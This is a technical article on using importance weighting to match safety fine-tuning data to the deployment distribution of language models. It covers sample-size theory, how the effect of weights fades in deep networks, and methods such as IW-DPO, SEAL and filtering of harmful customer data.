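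More fundamentally, these methods need a sample of risky deployment inputs, which nobody has before launch. Using a sample of all traffic instead would give the most weight to safety examples that look like harmless requests. So before launch, the developer has to guess what share of risky inputs will arrive in each format. That guess is enough to calculate weights by format, but not to correct for differences within a format.

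### Effective sample size

Weighting makes an average less precise because it relies more heavily on fewer examples. If each example's loss has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the weighted average is $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for an unweighted average of $n$ examples. Setting these equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)^2]}.$$

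The approximation holds because the average weight over the source is 1. The denominator is the second moment of the weights, which grows quickly when a few weights are large.

| Agentic share of the 1,000 examples | Weight of an agentic example | Second moment | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.8 | 360 |
| 1% | 50 | 25.3 | 40 |
| None | Undefined | Undefined | No weighting helps |

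With 100 agentic examples, the effective sample size is 360 because the 900 chat examples give a very precise estimate for the other half of deployment. That figure describes the precision of the overall average, but the developer still has only 100 examples of agentic inputs.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved that the second moment also controls a limit on target error. Let $\hat\varepsilon_w(h)$ be the weighted error of a fixed model $h$ on $n$ examples and $M$ the largest weight. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

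$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_w(h) + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the two added terms come to about 8 percentage points if the examples come from deployment. They come to 14 points if 10% of the examples are agentic and 49 points if 1% are. With 1% agentic examples, the developer could observe a weighted error of zero and still couldn't use this bound to rule out a deployment error close to one half.

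The largest possible weight can be a poor measure of how difficult reweighting is. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (Shalizi, 2012) compares two bell curves with the same spread and means of 0 and 0.05. They are almost identical, but the ratio between them, which is the weight, grows without limit in one tail. Inputs there are so rare that the second moment of the weights is only 1.0025, so weighting adds almost no difficulty.

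Reweighting works much less well when the source is narrower than the target. Cortes and colleagues simulated a classification task with this kind of mismatch. When the source's spread was 0.75 times the target's, the error fell fairly quickly as the training set grew. At 0.3 times, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples. Below about 0.71, the second moment of the weights is infinite because a few extreme examples receive enormous weights. Safety data could have the same problem if nearly all the examples are typical requests and deployment contains many unusual ones.

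### How the required sample grows with the divergence

The second moment can also exaggerate how many examples are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the required number is often close to

$$n \approx \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S) = \mathbb{E}_T[\log w(x)].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over target inputs. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A divergence of 5 nats requires about 150 examples, and 10 nats requires about 22,000.

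Many small differences can add up to a large divergence. Suppose a prompt has 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of source prompts and 70% of target prompts. Each feature adds only 0.08 nats of divergence, but the total is 8.2 nats, so reweighting needs about 3,700 examples. The second moment of the weights is about 2.8 million, so 3,700 examples would look worthless by the effective sample size formula.

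The figure of 3,700 is still only a rough estimate. The logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of almost 4 nats here, so the true requirement could be about 50 times higher or lower. Weighting tends to fail with fewer examples than the estimate, and good accuracy can take many more. In the upper bound Chatterjee and Diaconis proved, the main error term falls to 10% only at 10,000 times the estimate, though they say they did not try to make the bound tight.

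The rule is unreliable when the logarithm of the weight is rarely close to its average. In the example with 1% agentic data, the divergence is 1.6 nats, so five examples should be enough under the rule, but five examples would usually include no agentic ones. The logarithm is 3.9 for agentic examples and −0.7 for the rest, so it is never close to its average of 1.6.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a separate result for rare events, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates with its error terms. The result replaces the target distribution with the part of it where the event occurs. Suppose requests about nerve agents make up 0.1% of the safety data, and those examples are typical of such requests in deployment. The threshold for estimating how often such requests occur in deployment is then 1,000 safety examples, which would contain one such request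 on average.

### Checking for missing inputs

Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that a common check on weighted estimates, calculating their variance from the sample, can be badly misleading. In a simulation equivalent to the 100-feature example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, although the actual error showed that the estimate had not yet settled. This happens because a small sample usually misses the rare inputs with large weights, and so misses the variance they cause.

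They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate if that average is below a threshold such as 1%. In the example, the share is 0.5% with 100 agentic examples and 5% with 10, so only the collection with 100 would pass.

Neither this share nor the effective sample size can be used to detect a complete gap. If the safety data contain no agentic examples, all the weights are equal, so each is 0.1% of the total and the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a similar case, in which half of the target's probability falls on a single input that the sample will probably miss.

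The average weight can show the gap, because it should be close to 1 when the safety data cover all deployment inputs. With no agentic examples it is 0.5, because the safety data cover only half of deployment. But KLIEP forces the average to equal 1 and kernel mean matching keeps it close to 1, so the average doesn't show the gap under either method. A developer who uses them should check directly that the safety data include every format and category of harm expected in deployment.

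### Do flexible models need weighting?

Weighting the training loss is most useful when the model is too simple to give the right response everywhere. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1 and refuses everything above a single cut-off. The right cut-off is 0.6 for chat requests and 0.4 for agentic ones, because an agent can act on its mistakes. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both formats. If 90% of the training examples are chat requests, a cut-off of 0.6 gives the fewest training errors. In a deployment where 80% of inputs are agentic, that filter makes errors on 16% of inputs. Weighting the training examples to match the deployment mix moves the cut-off to 0.4 and reduces the error rate to 4%. A filter with a separate cut-off for each format would make no errors, with or without weights.

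*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proves that the best weights for a large sample depend on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the correct probabilities. If it is, equal weights are best. If it isn't, the best weight for each example is the ratio of its target probability to its source probability. With a moderate number of examples, the best weights lie between these two.

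A short argument in Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains why the weights stop mattering for a well-specified model. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that give the correct probabilities. For any input $x$ and any other parameters $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}[-\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big) \ge 0.$$

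Since $\theta^*$ minimises the expected loss at each input, it also minimises any weighted average of that loss over inputs. Reweighting the examples can then only make the estimate of $\theta^*$ less precise.

Shimodaira's result compared different choices of weights. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that no other kind of method does better either. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which is the unweighted training described above, is minimax optimal: up to a constant factor, no method that learns from labelled source data has a lower worst-case error. Its excess loss on the target, beyond that of the correct model, shrinks roughly in proportion to

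$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

The matrix $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how much information the source examples give about each parameter, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much errors in the parameters matter on the target. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Ordinary training can have a very large advantage over weighting. One of their examples is linear regression with independent source features that have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose there are 10 features and the target differs only in its means, which have moved by a total distance of 3. The trace rises from 10 to 19, so ordinary training needs about twice as many examples as it would without the shift. By contrast, the second moment of the importance weights is about 8,100.

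Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are so expressive that they are "approximately" well specified. If so, a developer fine-tuning a chat model has little to gain from weighting. But their theorem also requires a unique best setting of the parameters and enough examples to locate it. A language model with billions of parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 safety examples, meets neither condition, so the theorem is only a rough guide in practice.

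Flexible models also need coverage. A model with one refusal probability for chat requests and another for agentic inputs can learn about agentic inputs only from agentic examples. The trace, which is the target share divided by the source share, summed over the two formats, is 5.6 if 10% of the examples are agentic, 50.5 if 1% are, and infinite if none are. Weighting has no effect in this model, because multiplying the loss on every agentic example by 5 leaves their best refusal probability unchanged. Deep networks are more complicated because they share parameters between formats, and weights may affect what they learn first.

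Even if weighting doesn't improve training, it can help a developer choose between trained models. Sugiyama and colleagues argue this in response to the objection that a complex enough model makes weighting unnecessary. A very complex model has high variance, so a developer still has to choose the model's complexity, and selecting by an unweighted validation score favours models that do well on the source data. The same applies to choosing a learning rate or a stopping point.

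For example, suppose one version of the model makes errors on 1% of chat requests and 30% of agentic inputs, and another on 4% and 10%. On the developer's unweighted examples, the first version looks better, with an error of 3.9% compared with 4.6%. After weighting, the second is better for deployment, with an error of 7% compared with 15.5%. This comparison requires safety examples that the developer has kept out of training.

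### Clipped and flattened weights

When the weights are very uneven, a developer can clip or flatten them, accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance. Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with that limit. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where 0 weights all examples equally and 1 leaves the weights unchanged.

The table shows the effect of these weighting methods when only 10 of the 1,000 examples are agentic and the model's error is 1% on chat requests and 30% on agentic inputs. The weights in each row are rescaled to average 1. The true deployment error is 15.5%.

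| Weights | Agentic share of the weighted data | Effective sample size | Average estimate of deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1,000 | 1.3% |
| Flattened, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 9% | 600 | 3.6% |
| Clipped at 10 | 17% | 290 | 5.8% |
| Full | 50% | 40 | 15.5% |

Full weighting gives the right answer on average, but with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Clipping the weights at 10 reduces the standard error to about 2 points but makes the estimate almost 10 points too low. The clipped estimate is worse overall because the large weights correctly reflect how common agentic inputs are in deployment.

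Cortes and colleagues got a similar result in the simulation where the source was 0.75 times as spread out as the target. Clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are real than when they come from errors in estimating the ratio. In the same simulation, the error fell faster than with full weighting when they sorted the examples by weight, divided them into groups and gave each example its group's average weight.

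The best amount of flattening depends on things the developer usually doesn't know, such as how badly the model is misspecified. Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a single power $\lambda$ by fitting a linear model for each of several values and averaging the models' predictions. They proved that, when the model is misspecified, their average does as well in large samples as the best average of the same candidates. When the model is well specified, a suitable penalty moves the average towards no weighting, in line with Shimodaira's result.

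Adding agentic examples avoids the trade-off between bias and variance, as long as the new examples are typical of deployment. If the developer in the table writes 90 more such examples, for a total of 100, the effective sample size under full weighting rises from 40 to about 360 and the estimate stays unbiased.

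## Does reweighting still work in large language models?

Importance weights tend to lose their effect when a neural network trains long enough to fit every example. Fine-tuning usually stops well before that, so weights can still change how a chat model behaves. How much they change it depends on when training stops. In experiments with language models, weighting has brought modest gains, and the largest safety improvements have come from removing harmful examples.

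### Why the weights can lose their effect

Weights matter most when a model can't reduce its errors on some examples without making more on others, as with the filter that has a single cut-off for chat and agentic requests. A large network can often fit every training example, which removes this trade-off. If the loss on each example is zero, the weighted total is zero whatever the weights.

Many parameter settings may fit all the training examples, and they can behave differently on new inputs. Reweighting the examples could still matter by affecting which of these settings training reaches. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that it has no such effect in some models.

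Suppose a small model gives each input a refusal score by adding up one parameter for each of the input's features. The features are "chat", "agentic" and "harmful", and all three parameters start at zero. The developer has two training examples, a harmful chat request $x_1 = (1,0,1)$ and a harmful agentic input $x_2 = (0,1,1)$, and wants a score of 1 for both. With a squared loss, each training step is

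$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i q_i\,(y_i - \theta\cdot x_i)\,x_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the weight of example $i$, $y_i$ is the score the developer wants and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every step adds a multiple of $x_1$ and a multiple of $x_2$, so the parameters always have the form $(a, b, a+b)$. Both examples score 1 only if $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=1$, so training can only end at $a=b=1/3$. The weights affect the route but not the end point, as the scores for a learning rate of 0.1 show.

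| Training steps | Chat score, equal weights | Agentic score, equal weights | Chat score, weights 0.1 and 0.9 | Agentic score, weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dropping an example does change the end point. Without the chat example, training ends at $a=0$ and $b=1/2$, and chat requests score only 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires every weight to stay above zero.

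Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks with a squared loss. It also holds when the weights change during training, as in robust optimisation methods that keep increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest loss.

Language models use a logarithmic loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Once a classifier has separated its training examples, it can keep reducing this loss by scaling up its parameters. Almost all the remaining loss then comes from the examples nearest the decision boundary, and training moves the boundary towards the position with the widest margin. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights don't affect that position. Giving an example a weight of 5 is equivalent to including five copies of it in the same place, which leaves the margin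 unchanged.

The boundary can take a very long time to get there. For linear classifiers, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that after $t$ steps its distance from the widest-margin position is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log n + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the widest margin, $M$ caps how extreme the weights can be, and $p^*$ measures how much each example helps determine the final boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so their influence on this limit fades as $t$ grows, though going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves the limit.

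Xu and colleagues also showed that weights keep their effect on examples that the model cannot separate. Suppose a safety dataset contains the same prompt twice, once with a refusal and once with an answer. No model can fit both. If the refusal has a weight of 3 and the answer a weight of 1, the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives the refusal a probability of 75%, however long training lasts.

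### What happened in trained networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already observed the effect of weighting fade in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected the share of test images classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data it had no clear relationship to that share. They then took the majority label from nine runs at each weighting, and on a typical test image 82% of the weightings agreed. Among models trained with the same weighting from different random starting points, 78% agreed.

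Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, as in the toy model, and weighting the remaining examples did not undo it. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same pattern on the same image collection.

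L2 regularisation may work because it stops the parameters from growing without limit. Zhai and colleagues proved that in their setting the penalty must be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse, or the final model will still be close to the unweighted one. The size of the penalty therefore helps determine how much effect a weight of 5 has, and developers have to choose it without guidance from the theory of importance weighting.

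Another option is to change the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues argue that the weights fail because the usual loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. They used a loss that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/z^\alpha$ for a large margin $z$, and proved that the final boundary of a linear classifier then depends on the weights. In tests on images, the new loss with weights was up to 9% more accurate than the weighted standard loss. Under their theory, the weights should be more extreme than the usual ratio. If one class is 10 times as common as the other in training and equally common in deployment, the rarer class should get a weight of about 1,000. Flattening makes the weights less extreme and doesn't stop their effect from fading.

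### Does fine-tuning stop early enough?

The best direct evidence on fine-tuning comes from another experiment by Byrd and Lipton, who fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes through the data, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. In all their experiments, the effect of the weights began to fade only long after the model had fitted the training set perfectly. So the weights could still affect a chat model that quickly learns 1,000 safety examples.

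A short run also keeps the model close to where it started. Grangier and Iter (2021), in *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, give the limit

$$\|\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0\| \le \eta\, n_{\text{steps}}\, g_{\max},$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the parameters before and after fine-tuning and $g_{\max}$ is the largest update before multiplying by the learning rate. Three passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 16 take about 190 steps. Stopping this early acts as a form of regularisation, so the weights should still matter.

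Even with early stopping, however, a weight of 5 may not have the effect that the importance weighting formula prescribes. In the toy model, the weights create a gap of 0.34 between the two scores after 10 steps and 0.11 after 100, so the gap depends on the stopping point as well as the deployment mix. A developer would have to choose the stopping point with a weighted test on held-out safety examples.

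BERT is tiny by current standards, and the task had only two possible answers. The effect of reweighting may fade faster or slower in a chat model, which produces long responses.

### Importance-weighted DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $b$ be 1 if $y_1$ is better and −1 if $y_2$ is. DPO gives each response an implicit reward based on how much more probable it has become since training began:

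$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss for a pair is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(b\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. For safety data, the better response might be a refusal and the worse one a harmful answer.

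Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, multiply each pair's loss by the probability of the whole example in deployment divided by its probability in training:

$$w(x,y_1,y_2,b) = \frac{p_T(x,y_1,y_2,b)}{p_S(x,y_1,y_2,b)}.$$

The prompts, the responses and people's preferences can all change, so the method, IW-DPO, doesn't assume covariate shift. It assumes coverage and needs a small set of labelled preference pairs from deployment.

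IW-DPO estimates the weights by running training pairs and deployment pairs through the current model and reducing each pair to either its loss or its two rewards. A standard ratio-estimation method, such as kernel mean matching, then compares the training and deployment values and gives each training pair a weight. These values are much easier to compare than full prompts and responses, but they change as the model trains, so the weights have to change too.

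Lodkaew and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of shift. In each scenario, the training data mixed relevant and irrelevant pairs.

| Scenario | Training data | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | Helpful responses, some harmless and some harmful | Helpful and harmless responses |
| Culture | Preferences from American and Indian culture | Preferences from Indian culture |
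| Subject domain | Prompts about science and science fiction | Prompts about science |

Overall, IW-DPO improved the win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response) by about 4% over ordinary DPO. The gain was larger in the harmful-response and subject scenarios and smaller for culture. Performance fell under more severe shifts, as the theory of effective sample size would predict if fewer relevant pairs remained.

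The method used to estimate the ratio made little difference. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer general framework, but its improvements include a wider choice of estimators, so its benefit may be limited.

A 4% gain suggests that weights still have some effect in preference training, but the deployment labels make the task easier than the one a developer faces before launch.

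DPO may be a weak starting point for this kind of adaptation. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) trained a small model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news summaries. DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than a separate reward model, both here and when the responses changed instead of the prompts. Another way to handle such shifts is to train for the worst case in a range of possible deployments, which *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) does with robust optimisation.

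### When the model's own responses change

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the shift comes from training itself. People compare pairs of responses from an initial model $\pi_1$, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. The chat model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. As it trains, its responses become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model becomes less accurate, and the scores can keep rising while the responses get worse.

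Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as covariate shift in a misspecified model, the case in which Shimodaira's theory favours weighting. They pause training, weight the original comparisons to resemble the current model's responses, and retrain the reward model without collecting new labels. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one, the weight under the current model $\pi_i$ is

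$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

A language model can calculate these probabilities directly, so nobody has to estimate the ratio from samples. Coverage also holds formally, because a language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

The weights can still be extremely uneven. If two responses have 100 tokens each and every token has become 10% more probable, the weight for the pair is about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights with an exponent of 0.001, which turns 190 million into about 1.02. They also capped the probability ratio by comparing the current model with a mixture of the old and current models.

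The method performed well in tests judged by a larger reward model instead of humans. On a summarisation task, the small model Pythia 1B beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with standard reinforcement learning and 73.6% with the new method. Qwen 2.5 1.5B improved from 80.5% to 89.6%. On a chatbot task, Qwen's gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

The weights may have contributed little to this, since an exponent of 0.001 makes most of them almost equal. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the chat model close to a reference model. Standard training uses the initial model as the reference, while the new method switches to the current model after each stage, so the chat model can move further from the initial model. These comparisons with standard training don't separate the two effects. In a simple two-dimensional task, where the weights were not flattened, the retrained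 reward model did become more accurate near the current model's outputs.

### Weighting the user's data

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can apply weights to a customer's task data instead of to the safety data. If the dataset contains harmful examples, the company can give them less weight or remove them.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn the weights by asking how each one would affect safety after fine-tuning. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on the customer's example number $i$, and $\ell_j^{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ the loss on example number $j$ in a trusted set. SEAL chooses parameters $\omega$, which determine the weights $\sigma_i(\omega)$, by solving

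$$\min_\omega \sum_j \ell_j^{\text{safe}}(\theta_\omega), \qquad \text{where } \theta_\omega \text{ minimises } \sum_i \sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The inner problem fine-tunes a model on the weighted customer data, and the outer problem adjusts the weights so that this model fits the trusted examples. In practice, the algorithm trains one copy of the model on the customer data alone and another on both datasets. If the second copy fits a customer example worse than the first does, the example probably conflicts with the trusted data, and the algorithm lowers its weight.

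The experiments used a version that needs only one copy. It assumes that the model can fit every customer example almost perfectly, and when a model can do that, weights tend to stop mattering in long training. SEAL avoids this problem by using the weights only to rank the examples. It then drops the lowest-ranked 20% and fine-tunes on the rest with equal weights.

The main test combined 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. Shen and colleagues compared each method's responses with those of a model fine-tuned on all the data, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. On a set of harmful instructions, Llama 3 8B's win rate was 56% when examples were dropped at random, 64% when a few safety examples were added, 69% with SEAL, and 77% with SEAL and added safety examples together.

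Part of the benefit comes from training on less data. Training another model, Merlinite 7B, on only 20% of the examples improved its safety by about 15 points on average, whether the examples were selected by SEAL or at random. At 80%, the average gain was 16 to 19 points with SEAL and 5 with random selection. With a harmless dataset, SEAL improved the average win rate by only 1.5 points, and random selection did slightly better on the harmful instructions. SEAL is therefore mainly a defence against harmful customer data, and offers little protection against the loss of refusals that can follow benign fine-tuning.

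*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) introduced Safety Optimal Transport, which compares whole datasets. Optimal transport measures the distance between two distributions by the least total cost of moving probability from one to the other. Here the cost depends on how differently the original model represents two examples internally. If $P(w)$ is the weighted customer data, $Q$ a trusted set and $M$ a harmful set, the method minimises

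$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w),Q) - \lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(P(w),M).$$

The first term pulls the customer data towards the trusted examples, and the second pushes it away from the harmful ones. The trusted set had 50 examples, all from the customer's task, while the harmful set had 5,000 from a public dataset. The method then keeps the 80% of examples with the highest weights and trains on them with a weighted loss.

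In the tests, 10% of the customer data was harmful. An ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, which removed or replaced parts of the method, gave the following harmfulness scores for general instruction data (lower is safer).

| Method | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.426 |
| Weighted loss only | 0.377 |
| Dropping examples only | 0.205 |
| Dropping examples and weighted loss | 0.197 |
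| Full method, with general safety data as the trusted set | 0.543 |

Dropping examples accounts for nearly all the improvement. This result fits the theory, but the experiment isn't a fair test of weighting because the method passes the weights through an exponential function before training. The original weights add up to 1 over thousands of examples, so a typical one is about 0.0002. After the exponential, even an example with 100 times that weight counts only 2% more than a typical one. The weighted loss is therefore almost the same as an unweighted loss, and the fall from 0.426 to 0.377 may be chance.

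In the last row, the trusted examples came from a general safety dataset instead of the customer's task, and the model became more harmful than with no defence. A plausible reason is that general safety data contain many harmful questions with safe answers, so harmful customer examples resemble the trusted examples more closely than ordinary instructions do.

SEAL performed worse in these tests than in its own. On the same data, its harmfulness score was 0.361, compared with 0.360 for dropping 20% of examples at random. However, it beat random selection on two mathematics datasets.

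### Features that the weights leave out

Methods that calculate weights from text usually start by turning each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the representation can lack features that affect the right answer, either because it leaves out something in the text or because the text never contained it, such as who wrote a prompt. The weights cannot correct for changes in these missing features.

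Suppose half of a developer's agentic safety examples involve malicious emails and half malicious calendar invitations. The model's error is 10% on emails and 50% on invitations, which averages to 30%. In deployment, 90% of risky agentic inputs are invitations. If the representation records only whether an input is chat or agentic, the weighted estimate of deployment error is still 15.5%, as in the earlier example, but the true error is 23.5%.

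Lin and colleagues adapt a limit on the size of this bias:

$$|\text{bias}|^2 \le \rho^2\, C_Y^2\, C_D^2\, \sigma^2\, \nu^2.$$

The developer can estimate $\sigma^2$, the variation in the loss that the representation fails to predict, and $\nu^2$, the second moment of the weights. The other three quantities depend on the omitted features. $C_Y^2$ is the share of that unpredicted variation that the omitted features would explain, $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase the second moment of the weights, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their effects on the loss and on the weights. An omitted feature therefore causes bias only if it affects the model's errors and also becomes more or less common in deployment.

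In the example, $C_Y^2 \approx 0.13$, $C_D^2 \approx 0.58$, $\sigma^2 \approx 0.030$, $\nu^2 \approx 2.8$ and $\rho = 1$, so the limit is 8 percentage points, exactly the size of the error. A developer who didn't know about the two kinds of agentic input couldn't calculate this limit. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by comparison with observed features, then evaluating or training the model for the worst case those values allow. They report that this performs better in the target than standard adjustments.

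IW-DPO similarly loses information because it weights each pair by its loss alone. If the estimated ratio is accurate, the weighted average loss still matches the average loss in deployment, because the weights correct the distribution of the loss. But training depends on the direction in which each example moves the parameters. A chat request and an agentic input with the same loss can move them in different directions, yet they get the same weight even if only one is common in deployment.

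## What do bounds written for safety fine-tuning predict?

The domain adaptation bound applies to a classifier trained on one dataset. In safety mixing, a model trains on task data and safety data together, so the developer also has to decide how heavily to weight the safety data and how much task performance to give up. Chen and colleagues proved bounds for this situation in their work on safety–capability trade-offs. The bounds predict better results from safety data that match the target in both prompts and responses, and experiments show that the responses matter a lot. But the bounds are much too loose to explain why a small share of safety data can be enough. They also do not predict that badly matched data can leave a model less safe than no safety data at all.

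### Training on substitute safety data

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model can rarely get the original safety data, so it uses a substitute. Let $D_s$ be the distribution of prompts in the original safety data and $\mu_s(y\mid x)$ the distribution of responses to each prompt. Let $\hat D$ and $\hat\mu$ describe the substitute data in the same way, and $D_f$ and $\mu_f$ the task data. If $L_s(\theta)$, $\hat L(\theta)$ and $L_f(\theta)$ are the model's average losses, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, on the three distributions, fine-tuning minimises

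$$L_f(\theta) + \lambda \hat L(\theta).$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much the safety data count. If every example counts equally and a share $r$ of them are safety examples, then $\lambda = r/(1-r)$. A mix with 10% safety examples gives $\lambda = 0.11$, and a mix with 50% gives $\lambda = 1$.

Chen and colleagues measure lost safety by comparing the model's loss on the original safety data with the lowest loss that any distribution of responses could achieve. This safety gap equals an average Kullback–Leibler divergence:

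$$G_s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_s(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

The gap is zero if the model responds to the original prompts exactly as the original data do.

### The limit on lost safety

Suppose that $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ never exceeds a constant $C$, and that some setting of the parameters reproduces the substitute responses. Theorem 1, with the constants from its proof written out, limits the safety gap of the best-fitting model to

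$$\begin{aligned}
G_s(\theta) \le{}& \frac{2C}{\lambda} + 4C\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat D, D_s) + 4C\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat\mu(\cdot\mid x),\mu_s(\cdot\mid x))\big] \\
&+ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_s(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat\mu(\cdot\mid x))\big].
\end{aligned}$$

TV is total variation. The penalty term, $2C/\lambda$, falls as the safety data are given more weight. The next term measures the mismatch between the original and substitute prompts, and the last two measure the mismatch between their responses.

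The proof splits the gap into three differences. Writing $\hat L(\hat\mu)$ for the loss of a model that reproduces the substitute responses, and $L_s(\mu_s)$ for the lowest possible loss on the original data,

$$G_s(\theta) = [L_s(\theta) - \hat L(\theta)] + [\hat L(\theta) - \hat L(\hat\mu)] + [\hat L(\hat\mu) - L_s(\mu_s)].$$

The middle difference is how much worse the model fits the safety data because it also has to fit the task. Since $\theta$ minimises the combined loss, it does at least as well as the model that reproduces the substitute responses:

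$$L_f(\theta) + \lambda\hat L(\theta) \le L_f(\hat\mu) + \lambda\hat L(\hat\mu).$$

Rearranging gives

$$\hat L(\theta) - \hat L(\hat\mu) \le \frac{L_f(\hat\mu) - L_f(\theta)}{\lambda} \le \frac{2C}{\lambda}.$$

The other two differences compare losses on the original and substitute data. Because no loss exceeds $C$, each difference is at most proportional to the mismatch between the two datasets. The KL term appears because the lowest possible losses belong to different response distributions.

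The target here is the original safety data, but the proof doesn't depend on $D_s$ and $\mu_s$ coming first. The inequality would still hold if a developer replaced them with the risky inputs in deployment and the right responses to those inputs. It would then support matched safety data, provided that both the prompts and the responses match.

### The cost to the task

Theorem 2 limits the capability gap $G_f$, which is the model's loss on the task above the lowest possible loss:

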